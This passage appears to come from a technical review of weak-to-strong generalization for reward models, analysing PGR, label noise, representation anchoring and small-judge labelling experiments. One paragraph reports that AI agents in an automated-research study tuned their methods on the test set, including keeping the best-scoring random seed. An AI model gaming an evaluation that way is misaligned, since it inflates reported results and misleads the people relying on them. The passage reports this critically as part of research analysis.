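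That reasoning is not quite complete, because even a constant PGR of 10% per step would produce a small gain. Suppose the small model has 60% accuracy, and the medium-sized and large models have ceilings of 65% and 70%. The medium-sized model, trained on the small model's labels, reaches 60.5%. The large model, trained on the medium-sized model's labels, then recovers a tenth of the remaining 9.5 points and reaches 61.45%, compared with 61% if the small model supervises it directly. Preliminary experiments could easily miss a difference of less than half a point. There may also have been no gain at all, because the medium-sized model had learned the small model's mistakes and passed them on.

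Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, found some benefit from an intermediate model in later reward-modeling and preference-optimization experiments. But they measured how often a strong student behaves well on cases the weak model understands and badly on cases it does not, which is narrower than overall accuracy.

### What a base model knows about preferences

Burns and colleagues' preferred explanation, suggested in the 2024 conference version of their paper, is that comparing chatbot answers may not be a natural or salient task for a base model. A task is salient if the information it requires is easy to find in the model's internal representations before the model sees any labels. Even poor labels may then be enough to point the student to that information.

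Salience plausibly differs between the two kinds of task. Keeping track of which claims are true helps a model predict science books, but very little text on the internet depends on which of two chatbot replies a paid labeler would choose. A large base model may represent everything that goes into that judgment, such as accuracy, relevance and tone, without having combined it into anything like a single measure of quality. The student would then have to learn the combination from the weak labels, so it would learn the supervisor's version.

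Burns and colleagues tested this by making the task more familiar. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all their candidate replies, even those labelers had ranked worst, without telling it which replies people had preferred. They called this step generative fine-tuning. The idea came from earlier work where a language model trained on online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment, although nobody had marked the reviews as positive or negative.

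Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10–20 points. It also made models trained on human labels more accurate, so the researchers applied it to the strong ceiling too before calculating PGR. Combined with stopping training at the best step, it raised PGR to about 30–40%, close to what students achieved on language tasks and chess. However, a developer without true labels could not identify that step. Generative fine-tuning alone would raise PGR from about 10% to 20–30%, which is 2–3 points of accuracy when the gap is 10 points.

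Giving the ceiling model the same generative fine-tuning as the student still leaves the comparison somewhat unfair, because the supervisor doesn't get it. Suppose the fine-tuning adds one point of accuracy to any large model, whatever labels it learns from later. The student rises from 61% to 62% and the ceiling from 70% to 71%, while the supervisor stays at 60%. PGR then rises from 10% to 18%, even though the student has learned nothing more from the weak labels. But when the researchers gave the supervisors the extra training too, PGR still improved. A uniform gain for all three models would have left PGR unchanged, so the fine-tuning seems to have helped the students in particular, unless large models benefit from it more than small ones.

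Another complication is that some of the replies came from people or from models stronger than the student. Burns and colleagues warn that predicting such replies may teach the student what good answers look like, which a weak supervisor could not have shown it. If better writers produced a large share of the replies and usually won their comparisons, a student could learn to favor the typical reply without seeing any preferences. Part of the 10–20 points may therefore come from the writers' ability rather than from knowledge the student already had. The researchers proposed testing this by collecting replies only from weaker models, but left it for future work.

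Stronger writers could also help explain why PGR was low before any generative fine-tuning, although Burns and colleagues do not suggest this. A very small model may be unable to tell which of two well-written replies is more accurate. If it relies instead on their length, format and confidence, its mistakes will follow patterns that a student can easily learn. Collecting replies from weaker models would also test this idea. If the idea is right, PGR without generative fine-tuning should rise when the replies are simple enough for the supervisor to judge.

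Nobody has yet tested whether low salience caused the 2023 result. Burns and colleagues studied salience on language tasks by prompting models with a few examples and by training simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the models' internal representations. They report neither test for preferences. If low salience is the explanation, a probe should fall much further short of full fine-tuning on human preferences than on a typical language task.

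Later results are compatible with the salience explanation but do not establish it. Le and colleagues used instruction-tuned Llama models, which had seen far more chatbot answers than a base model. Students trained on plain weak labels recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap on held-out pairs from the same dataset. But these experiments also used different data and a student only eight times the size of its supervisor. The ceiling was also never much more than 5 points above the supervisor, which makes PGR unstable.

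### Noisy labels

Random errors in the test labels cannot by themselves produce the low PGR, even though preference labels are noisier than the answers to science questions. Burns and colleagues do not attribute the low PGR to this noise.

Random flips change a measured accuracy by the same formula as a preference rate. If a model ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly and random flips reverse a share $e$ of the test labels, its measured accuracy is

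$$a'=e+(1-2e)\,a.$$

The same constant $e$ is added to the accuracy of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, so it disappears when one is subtracted from another. Every difference shrinks by the same factor, $1-2e$, which cancels in the ratio:

$$\text{PGR}'=\frac{(1-2e)(\text{student}-\text{supervisor})}{(1-2e)(\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor})}=\text{PGR}.$$

Here is the earlier example with 20% of the test labels flipped. The last row assumes a test set of 5,000 pairs and a student that agrees with its supervisor on 80% of them.

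| | True labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 60% | 56% |
| Student's accuracy | 61% | 56.6% |
| Ceiling's accuracy | 70% | 62% |
| Student's gain | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Ceiling's gain | 10 points | 6 points |
| PGR | 10% | 10% |
| Standard error of PGR | about 6 points | about 11 points |

Noise makes PGR harder to measure because it shrinks the gains without shrinking the sampling error. With 20% of labels flipped, the standard error is larger than the PGR, and restoring the original precision takes 2.8 times as many test pairs. A single PGR of 10% would then be weak evidence. But Burns and colleagues trained many combinations of supervisor and student, and almost all of them had PGRs between 0% and 20%. If the true PGR were 50%, random measurement error should have pushed some results well above 50% as well as below it.

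Noise in the human training labels could lower or raise PGR. The supervisor learns from a limited number of these labels, so some random errors leave it with lasting misjudgments, which it repeats whenever it labels a similar pair. The errors have become systematic by the time the student learns from them, which would lower PGR. But the ceiling model learns from the noisy human labels directly, and if this lowers its performance more than the student's, PGR goes up.

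Researchers could test this on a language task with reliable answers by flipping a share of the true labels, training both the supervisor and the ceiling on the resulting labels, and checking whether PGR falls toward 10% as the share grows. The 2023 experiments with random errors do not settle this, because the student was trained directly on the flipped labels and could average out the errors.

### Preferences that the student has no way to know

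The last explanation is that the ceiling may learn things that have little to do with the quality of an answer. Labelers follow written instructions and share habits and tastes. For instance, they may prefer replies that begin with a direct answer, or dislike a certain way of refusing a request. A large model trained on their labels can learn these preferences, which raises its test accuracy because the same kind of labelers made the test labels.

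A student trained by a weak supervisor is in a worse position, because a supervisor too small to learn a quirk in the labelers' preferences produces labels that don't reflect it. The student also can't infer the quirk from its own knowledge, as it could a fact about the moon, because the quirk is a convention of one group of labelers. This would make preferences different from most language tasks, where a capable model can often work out the right answer without knowing who wrote the test.

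Suppose 8 points of the ceiling's 10-point lead come from such quirks and 2 come from better judgment of the answers. A student that recovers half of the 2 points and none of the 8 gains 1 point, so its PGR is 10%. On this account, the student did as well as it did on language tasks at the part it could have known, and its PGR is low because the test also counted matching the quirks as correct.

Quirks can also hide real improvement. Suppose the student would have scored 63%, but on 2% of pairs it chooses an accurate short reply where the labelers, and the supervisor trained on their labels, chose a longer and worse one. Those choices count as mistakes, so measured accuracy falls to 61% and PGR from 30% to 10%, although the student has become a better judge. Unlike random flips, these label errors do not cancel out of the ratio.

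This explanation is also an inference that Burns and colleagues did not make or test. Their generative fine-tuning result is evidence against the idea that quirks made up nearly all of the ceiling's lead. If they had, training on replies without rankings should have helped very little, because the rankings are what reveal the labelers' tastes, but it recovered another 10–20% of the gap. The rest of the missing gain could still be mostly quirks.

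The best later evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who trained large reward models on the true labels of one preference dataset and tested them on another about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. On average, these models scored 5.2 points lower than models trained on the second dataset's labels. In eleven of the twelve settings, the ceiling beat the weak supervisor by less than 5.2 points on the ceiling's own dataset. So much of a ceiling's accuracy can come from features specific to one dataset. These features include more than labelers' quirks, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the style and source of their answers.

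A cleaner test would have a second group of labelers, working from different instructions, judge the same test pairs. Researchers could then recalculate the accuracy of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling against the new labels. If the ceiling's lead over the supervisor shrank while the student's gain stayed the same, the original PGR would have understated how much the student learned.

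## Do later reward models trained on weak labels hold up on new preference data?

On new preference data, reward models trained on weak labels usually stay more accurate than the weak models that labeled their training data. Their accuracy can still fall sharply on a new dataset, but large models trained on true labels show most of the same drop. The best evidence comes from experiments that Le and colleagues published in May 2026, using open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. There is little evidence yet from larger models.

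### Testing on other people's comparisons

Le and colleagues used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. Three of their datasets are about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three are about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each student, the larger model in a pair, trained on weak labels for one dataset. The researchers tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets about the same quality, which neither the student nor its supervisor had trained on.

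Datasets that measure the same quality can still differ in answer length and in who labeled them. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Human annotators labeled both of those, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Because the datasets differ in several ways at once, the experiments can't show which difference causes a drop in accuracy.

The paper reports three differences, all in percentage points of accuracy. The home gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the home dataset. The transfer gain is the same subtraction on a new dataset. The net transfer score reduces the transfer gain by anything the student lost at home:

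$$\text{net transfer}=\text{transfer gain}-\max(0,\ \text{supervisor at home}-\text{student at home}).$$

For example, one Llama student beat its supervisor by 8.06 points on a new dataset but was 2.12 points worse on the original dataset, so its net transfer score is 5.94. A student can have a positive transfer gain without being accurate, because the new data are also new to the supervisor, whose accuracy on them may be close to chance.

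### Most of the lead survives the move

Le and colleagues compared plain training on weak labels with the 2023 confidence loss and with SEAM. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) designed SEAM to improve the labels themselves, as described in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For each pair of answers, the untrained strong model writes a short decision tree of principles for judging them. The weak model then picks out the informative parts of the tree and uses them to choose the label.

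Averaging the accuracies in the appendix of Le and colleagues' paper gives the following gains over the supervisor, across 12 tests at home and 24 on new datasets:

| How the 8-billion-parameter model was trained | Average home gain | Average transfer gain | New-dataset tests in which it did worse than the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak labels | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Confidence loss | 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
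| SEAM | −6.5 | 0.8 | 11 |
| True labels (the ceiling) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1 |

The plain student's lead over its supervisor was larger on new datasets than on in-distribution data. The ceiling's lead was also larger, which suggests that a large model's extra knowledge matters more on unfamiliar data. Dividing the student's average lead by the ceiling's gives a PGR of a little over half on in-distribution data and about two thirds on new datasets.

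Le and colleagues' own reading is less optimistic. They stress that success on the training dataset can hide failure on others, and some of their individual results show this. A Qwen student trained on weak labels for Anthropic Harmless scored 73.3% on that dataset, slightly above its ceiling's 72.7%. On RAIL it scored 83.3%, barely better than its supervisor's 82.7% and well short of the ceiling's 87.5%. The matching Llama student also beat its ceiling on Harmless but gained nothing on RAIL. Anyone who had tested these two students only on Harmless would have concluded that weak labels were as good as true ones.

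A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful had the lowest accuracy of any plain student. Its accuracy fell from 75.7% on HelpSteer3 to 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not far above guessing. Its ceiling also fell, from 79.3% to 61.0%, so most of the drop came from changing datasets. But the ceiling was still 6.6 points above the student on Anthropic Helpful, which shows that the weak labels lowered accuracy further.

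Le and colleagues separate the average effect of switching datasets from that of weak labels. On a new dataset, the plain student was 6.4 points less accurate on average than a large model trained on that dataset's own true labels. Switching datasets would have lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even if the student had been trained on true labels, which leaves 1.2 points for the weak labels. On the original dataset, weak labels lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, so they did about as much harm there as on new data. Results varied widely across the 24 tests, with the plain student more accurate than a model trained on the original dataset's true labels in nine and 3 to 7 points less accurate in five.

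SEAM's students were less accurate than their supervisors on data from their training dataset in ten of the 12 settings, by as much as 15.7 points. Yet the student with the 15.7-point loss, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, scored 62.9% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 61.0% for the model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels. One possible explanation is that labels based on the strong model's principles follow a dataset's conventions less closely, which lowers accuracy on that dataset and sometimes raises it on others. This can't fully explain the results, because SEAM also did badly on many new datasets.

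### When the ceiling is no higher than the supervisor

The PGR of 1,537.5% that Le and colleagues report belongs to a Qwen student trained with the confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its supervisor scored 87.97% at home, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{89.20-87.97}{88.05-87.97}=\frac{1.23}{0.08}=15.375.$$

The numerator is a modest gain, but the denominator is only 0.08 points, equivalent to one of the 1,222 test pairs. Each accuracy is an average over three training runs, and runs of the same model typically differed by about half a point. If the ceiling model had ranked two fewer pairs correctly, the PGR would have been about −1,500%, even with the student's accuracy unchanged.

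In four of the six Qwen settings, the ceiling, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on true labels, scored less than one point above the 1.7-billion-parameter model. PGR is almost uninformative about weak supervision in these settings because there was so little gap to recover.

Even a bad reward model can have a huge PGR. On the same PKU-SafeRLHF data, the Qwen student trained with SEAM beat its supervisor by 3.4 points, for a PGR of 4,200%. But it did 8.5 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless and 2.7 points worse on RAIL. The student with the PGR of 1,537.5% did only 0.4 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless, which is within the variation between runs, and 1.5 points better on RAIL.

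Plain students beat their ceiling in five of the 12 settings when tested on data from the same dataset they were trained on. The name "ceiling" assumes that true labels make the best training data, but each true label is a single judgment, and some are wrong. A supervisor's probabilities have already smoothed out some of the random mistakes and also indicate which pairs are close, which could make them easier to learn from. Le and colleagues did not test this explanation.

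### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites useful knowledge. For example, a pretrained model may already distinguish a correct account of the moon illusion from a confidently stated myth. If the weak labels happen to correlate with length or tone, fine-tuning can reshape the model's internal features around those cues, which then fail on another dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, penalizes changes to the model's internal features.

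Before training, the researchers make a frozen copy of the pretrained strong model. During training, the student and the copy both process each answer. At a chosen layer, each model represents every token by a list of $d$ numbers, called a hidden state. The penalty for an answer with $T$ tokens is the average squared difference between the student's hidden states $h_t$ and the copy's $h_t^{0}$:

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_t^{0}\rVert^2.$$

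The researchers add the penalties for the two answers to the usual loss for matching the supervisor's probability $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)+\lambda\,\big[D(x,y_a)+D(x,y_b)\big].$$

The student can still change, but only if the change improves the match with the weak labels by enough to outweigh the penalty. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, but it restrains a policy's output probabilities rather than its hidden states. The researchers discard the copy after training, so it adds no overhead when the finished reward model runs. Training took about 14% longer in the run they timed.

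The standard version applies the penalty at the last layer, whose hidden states feed directly into the score. A middle-layer version applies it halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, leaving the last layers free to adapt. The last-layer version was more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, though often only slightly.

Anchored students had an average home gain of 2.3 points and an average transfer gain of 3.4, close to the figures for models trained on true labels. They were never less accurate than their supervisors on home data. Le and colleagues also count the method as best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other weak-label methods, but this somewhat overstates its advantage. The 60 comparisons are 12 home gains, 24 transfer gains and 24 net transfer scores, so each new-dataset test counts twice, and the net scores also penalize the other methods for doing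 badly on home data. On new-dataset accuracy alone, anchoring came first in 11 of 24 comparisons.

Part of the benefit seems to come from limiting how much training changes the student, whatever the method. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, stopping training early raised the transfer gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 3.8 points. Penalizing changes in the model's parameters raised it to 4.2, and anchoring, which penalizes changes in its hidden states, raised it to 8.2. On UltraFeedback, however, the parameter penalty did better than anchoring, with a gain of 9.0 points against 7.9. For the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping made transfer worse.

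The researchers also checked whether the anchored model's hidden states contained more of the relevant information. They froze three Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and used true labels to fit a linear classifier to each one's hidden states. With the anchored student, the classifier scored 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 71.1% and 55.1% with the plain student. These results are consistent with their theory, but they come from a single combination of model and training dataset.

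The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.0001, the smallest tested, so an even lighter penalty might work better. The ceiling models were trained without the penalty, so it is unclear whether anchoring corrects for weak supervision in particular or helps any reward model transfer. Training an anchored model on true labels would help answer this.

Anchoring failed in one of the 24 tests on new datasets. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%. The model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels scored 58.4%, also below the supervisor, so better HelpSteer3 labels would not have solved the problem.

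In a small test of practical use, Llama reward models chose among four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. The plain student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best answer 45.2% of the time, and the anchored student did so 48.9% of the time. Random guessing would get 25%. Le and colleagues did not train a policy against either reward model.

### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar answers

In those experiments, the supervisor labeled pairs from the dataset it had trained on, and the data became unfamiliar only at the final test. A person overseeing an AI system might have to label unfamiliar material from the start. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied that problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained reward models with half a billion parameters on comparisons about helpfulness and used them to label pairs about harmlessness. They then used DPO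 to train a student policy with 7 billion parameters on those labels, so the results concern the quality of weak labels rather than a strong reward model.

GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answers were more harmless than those from before training. The weak model won 59.8% of the time, the student 61.4% and the ceiling 67.0%, which gives a PGR of 22%. When the supervisor had trained on harmlessness comparisons, the PGR was 23%. The supervisor's lack of harmlessness training therefore seems to have done little damage, but the student had three times as many training pairs in that case, which may have made up for worse labels. The gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. The student led the weak model by 1.6 points, and a win rate near 60% on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

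Using several supervisors helped more. Jeon and colleagues trained three supervisors that differed only in their random seeds. Averaging their judgments raised the PGR to 41% on unfamiliar pairs but left it at 22% on familiar ones. Their method, RAVEN, starts with pairs on which all three supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor while it trains the student. It reached a PGR of 59% on unfamiliar pairs and 53% on familiar ones. It also has the advantage of needing no true labels to decide how to weight the supervisors.

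### Beyond 8 billion parameters

The main test on a larger model came from Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), in which nine AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. The strong model picked the better of two chatbot answers, and some test pairs came from two benchmarks not used in training. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days.

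The second figure probably overstates how well the agents' methods would do on fresh data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. The best method did carry over to other kinds of task, with a PGR of 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The second-best method made the student worse on code.

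Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's production data. It raised accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects weak labels by prompting the strong base model to choose between the answers, and on these comparisons the base model's preferences were too slight to help. This fits the suggestion from the 2023 experiments that judging chatbot answers is not a salient task for a base model. But Wen and colleagues suspect the prompt was at fault, because it had the model reply only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. One method on one dataset is too little evidence to show that weak supervision stops working at this scale.

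### Ordinary reward models also struggle

Reward models trained on the usual human or AI labels also have trouble with unfamiliar preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the best answer depends on what the user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same basic request, written in different styles, and four versions of the request that each call for one of those answers. For a request to define armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a user who asks for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always scores one style highest will get most of the four versions wrong.

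Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and language models prompted to act as judges. The most accurate on pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork family, picked the right answer 70.0% of the time. A much larger prompted model had the highest accuracy when choosing among all four answers, at 49.3%. Rewording a request without changing its meaning often changed the ranking. The Skywork model ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time.

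These scores aren't directly comparable with Le and colleagues' accuracies. Language models wrote RMGAP's answers and requests, the benchmark covers only preferences about style, and an error may occur because a reward model failed to account for an instruction rather than because it learned the habits of one dataset. Still, the comparison makes it unreasonable to attribute every failure of a weakly supervised reward model to its supervisor. Testing such a model on RMGAP alongside its ceiling would show how much of the shortfall comes from weak labels.

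## Can a small model's preference labels align a larger model?

On chat and summarization data, a large model trained on a small model's labels can do about as well as one trained on human labels. The main evidence comes from Tao and Li, whose smallest labeling model had 125 million parameters and labeled data for models up to a hundred times its size. They also suggest, based on small differences, that such labels can be better than human ones. Their control experiments indicate that much of the improvement would have happened even with far worse labels.

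### The experiment

Tao and Li took comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, filtered them by length, and split the remaining training pairs, about 100,000, into two parts. They used the human labels on the first part to train the judge, an open model from 2022 called OPT-125M, first to imitate the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then with DPO. They then used the judge's implicit reward to choose the preferred answer in every pair of the second part.

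The larger policy went through the same two steps on the second part, using the judge's labels. A second copy of the policy trained on the same pairs with the original human labels, so the two copies differed only in the source of their labels. The policies were OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and three newer models with about 7 billion: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

A gold reward model built on Mistral scored each copy's answers to test prompts. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy averaged 2.2 before any training, 4.63 after training on human labels and 4.84 after training on the judge's labels. The Mistral policy scored 7.19 with human labels and 7.90 with the judge's. The judge's labels matched or beat human labels at every policy size, on both summaries of Reddit posts and chat, and two other gold reward models gave the same overall result.

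The evidence for the lead over human labels is weaker than the evidence for the tie. When Tao and Li repeated the 1.3-billion-parameter experiment with five other random splits, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14 between runs. If the runs were independent, the difference of 0.14 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23. Mistral's lead was bigger, but it depended on the judge. Labels from two other small models, GPT-Neo and Pythia, gave scores of 7.27 and 8.01.

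GPT-4 found no clear winner either. It compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts for each of five policies, including Mistral, and the copy trained on weak labels won close to half the time for every policy. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 points, so this test could miss a modest advantage for either copy.

Even when the judge had human labels for only a sixteenth of the data, or roughly 6,000 comparisons, the policy trained on its labels was close to the one trained on human labels. But a developer with 6,000 human comparisons could also train the large policy on them directly, and the main experiments do not compare the two options. Direct training might do well, because the human-labeled policy's score fell only from 4.63 to 4.57 when it trained on about 40% fewer pairs.

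### How much did the labels matter?

OPT-125M agreed with the human label on 60.6% of pairs, not far above the 50% it would get by guessing. Tao and Li trained the 1.3-billion-parameter policy on different subsets of the data to find out how such labels could work so well. They also reversed 39.4% of the human labels at random to make a noisy set with the same 60.6% agreement.

In the table, the "preferred answer's lead" is the average gold reward of the answer labeled preferred minus that of the other answer. For the three random sets, the lead is calculated from the full set of human labels, since choosing pairs at random should leave the average unchanged.

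| Training pairs | Agreement with humans | Preferred answer's lead | Policy's gold reward | Gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, human labels | 100% | 1.5 | 4.63 | 2.41 |
| All, judge's labels | 60.6% | 1.2 | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Only where the judge agrees with the human | 100% | 2.3 | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Only where the judge contradicts the human | 0% | −0.4 | 4.01 | 1.79 |
| All, human labels with 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | 0.3 | 3.91 | 1.69 |
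| Random 60.6%, human labels | 100% | 1.5 | 4.57 | 2.35 |
| Random 39.4%, all human labels reversed | 0% | −1.5 | 1.53 | −0.69 |

The judge's labels retain about 80% of the human labels' average lead, while randomly reversed labels with the same agreement rate retain only about 20%. The judge errs mostly on pairs of answers that are close in quality, so its mistakes do little harm. Random reversals affect clear-cut pairs as often as close ones. This explains how labels with 60.6% agreement can train a policy nearly as well as human labels, and shows that agreement is a poor measure of how useful labels are.

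Surprisingly, training only on pairs where the judge contradicted the human still raised the gold reward by 1.79. Tao and Li take this as a sign that the contradictory labels are informative, but a simpler explanation is that most of the gain did not depend on the labels. The two answers in those pairs had nearly equal gold rewards, so the labels carried almost no information about quality as the gold model measures it. The randomly reversed human labels, which were also almost uninformative, produced nearly the same gain, 1.69.

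The answers were much better than the untrained policy's. Even those that human annotators had rejected averaged 4.2, compared with 2.2 for the policy. OPT-1.3B was a plain text predictor, so imitating almost any of these answers could have taught it to reply like an assistant.

On this reading, about 1.7 of the 2.61 points came from supervised fine-tuning and exposure to the answers, and about 0.9 from labels that were better than near-random. The split is rough because it relies on single runs, and repeated runs of the main experiment varied by about 0.35. Labels that consistently favor the worse answer can cancel whatever the policy learns from seeing the answers. When the researchers reversed every human label in a random set of pairs, the policy ended up worse than before training.

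The missing control is the policy's score after supervised fine-tuning but before DPO. Tao and Li did test DPO without fine-tuning, and the gain fell from 2.61 to 1.61 with the judge's labels and from 2.41 to 1.55 with human labels. Fine-tuning therefore added about a point when combined with DPO. It might have added more without DPO, because both steps can teach a policy to answer like an assistant.

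The table also suggests that better labels stop helping once they are good enough. Raising the preferred answer's lead from 0.3 to 1.2 came with a 0.9 increase in the policy's score, but raising it further, to 1.5 or 2.3, brought no visible improvement. If the score levels off like this, a tie between weak and human labels shows that both were good enough for this policy and this test, but not that they were equally good.

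### When the judge and the human disagree

The gold reward model preferred the judge's choice in 44.3% of the pairs where the judge and the human annotator disagreed. In one of these pairs, a user asked which vegetables have the most health benefits. The annotator preferred a reply that only asked whether the user meant nutrients, while the judge, OPT-125M, preferred one that named kale, broccoli and other vegetables. The gold model scored the annotator's choice 3.25 and the judge's choice 6.82, and most readers would probably also prefer the judge's choice.

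Tao and Li conclude that the judge's labels are better than human ones in nearly half of these cases. That is true by the gold model's scores, but it does not make the judge as reliable as the annotator. When two equally reliable judges disagree about which of two answers is better, each is right half the time, whether both are experts or both are guessing. A figure of 44.3% means that the judge was slightly less reliable than the annotator. The disagreements made up 39.4% of all pairs, so the difference in accuracy is

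$$0.394\times(0.557-0.443)\approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points. If the gold model itself makes random mistakes, it understates that difference.

Many of the disagreements seem to have had no clear right answer. The researchers asked GPT-4 to pick the better response in each of 100 disputed pairs ten times and recorded how often it made its more common choice. The average was 66%, against 84% for pairs on which the judge and the human agreed. Ten tosses of a fair coin would average 62%, so GPT-4 was only slightly more consistent than chance on the disputed pairs. It favored the judge's choice 46% of the time.

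The researchers also tested whether the policy had simply copied the judge. For each test prompt, they measured how similar each model's answer was to the one human annotators had preferred. The weakly trained policy's similarity scores correlated more closely with those of the policy trained on human labels ($R^2=0.58$) than with the judge's ($R^2=0.49$). This is weak evidence against copying, because the two policies are versions of the same large model and would resemble each other whatever labels they had learned from.

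### Do larger judges give better labels?

Tao and Li found that labels from larger models did not produce a noticeably better policy. They trained OPT-1.3B on preference labels from OPT-125M, another OPT-1.3B, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GPT-4. The first three sets of labels gave similar results, and GPT-4's labels did no better than OPT-125M's and in some cases did worse.

GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the other judges had trained on tens of thousands of choices by the same pool of annotators, while GPT-4 received only a prompt asking which answer was better. The result is evidence that training on a task can make up for a very large difference in size, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is worse at recognizing a good answer. GPT-4 might well have won if it had been trained on the same comparisons.

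Size seems to matter much more for judges that rely on a prompt than for judges trained on human comparisons. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 judges of four sizes and measured how often they agreed with human labels on chat and summaries. Average agreement rose only from 62.5% at half a billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion, so there was little reason to expect policies trained on their labels to differ. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 to compare summaries and found agreement of 62.7%, 73.8% and 78.0%, from smallest to largest. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the PaLM 2 judges were tested only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident.

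Part of the problem for PaLM 2 XS, the smallest prompted judge, was that the order of the summaries affected its choices. When the two summaries were swapped, it chose the same position again 56% of the time, nearly always the second. The largest model chose the same position 18% of the time.

### A judge the same size as the policy

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a judge has to be larger than the policy it trains. Their method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human comparisons in RLHF with a language model's. In the main experiments, a large PaLM 2 model labeled data for the smallest one, PaLM 2 XS. The researchers then repeated the summarization experiment with PaLM 2 XS as both judge and policy. The judge had been trained to follow instructions in general, but not on human comparisons of summaries.

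For each pair of summaries, the judge wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability that one was better. It did this with the summaries in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two probabilities. If the judge simply favors whichever summary comes second, the average is near 50%, so the pair gets an uncertain label instead of a wrong one. The researchers trained a reward model on these averages, then used its scores to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

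Human raters compared the results with summaries from the policy before reinforcement learning:

| Source of the reward | Win rate | Win rate after correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Large judge's labels | 71% | 59% |
| Same-size judge's labels | 68% | 59% |
| Same-size judge, scoring answers directly | 74% | 65% |

The same-size judge therefore did nearly as well as the large one, although its labels agreed with people 15 percentage points less often. The difference between the two policies' win rates, 68% and 71%, was not statistically significant, and it disappeared after correcting for length. About half of each policy's margin above 50% came from writing longer summaries. The correction is approximate because it relies on a simple model of how length affects raters' choices.

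The method in the last row skips the reward model. The judge scored every new summary from 1 to 10 during training, so its feedback stayed current as the policy's writing changed. Lee and colleagues also tried this for helpfulness, with the same model as judge and starting policy. Raters preferred the trained policy's replies to the starting policy's 66% of the time. A model can therefore use its own judgments to improve its answers, presumably because it can recognize a better answer more reliably than it can write one.

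These results come from human ratings, so they do not depend on a gold reward model that might favor the same outputs as the judge. But the judge was the same size as the policy, so it was not a weak supervisor in the sense of the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. The experiment shows that the judge does not have to be more capable than the policy, but it does not test a judge that is much less capable.

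### Results with newer models

In 2026, Afzali and colleagues repeated Tao and Li's method as a baseline for their own method, which gives more weight to labels the judge is confident about. They used OPT, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models as policies, the newest of which date from 2024. They trained the judges, OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 30% of the human comparisons and used them to label the rest.

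The measure was also different: the share of test prompts on which a gold reward model scored the policy's answer after preference training above its answer after supervised fine-tuning alone. A result of 50% means that preference training added nothing, so the measure isolates the effect of that step, which the 2024 experiments could not do. Each figure below is an average over four policy sizes.

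| Policies | Chat, human labels | Chat, weak labels | Summaries, human labels | Summaries, weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B–13B | 59.9% | 61.2% | 55.2% | 50.0% |
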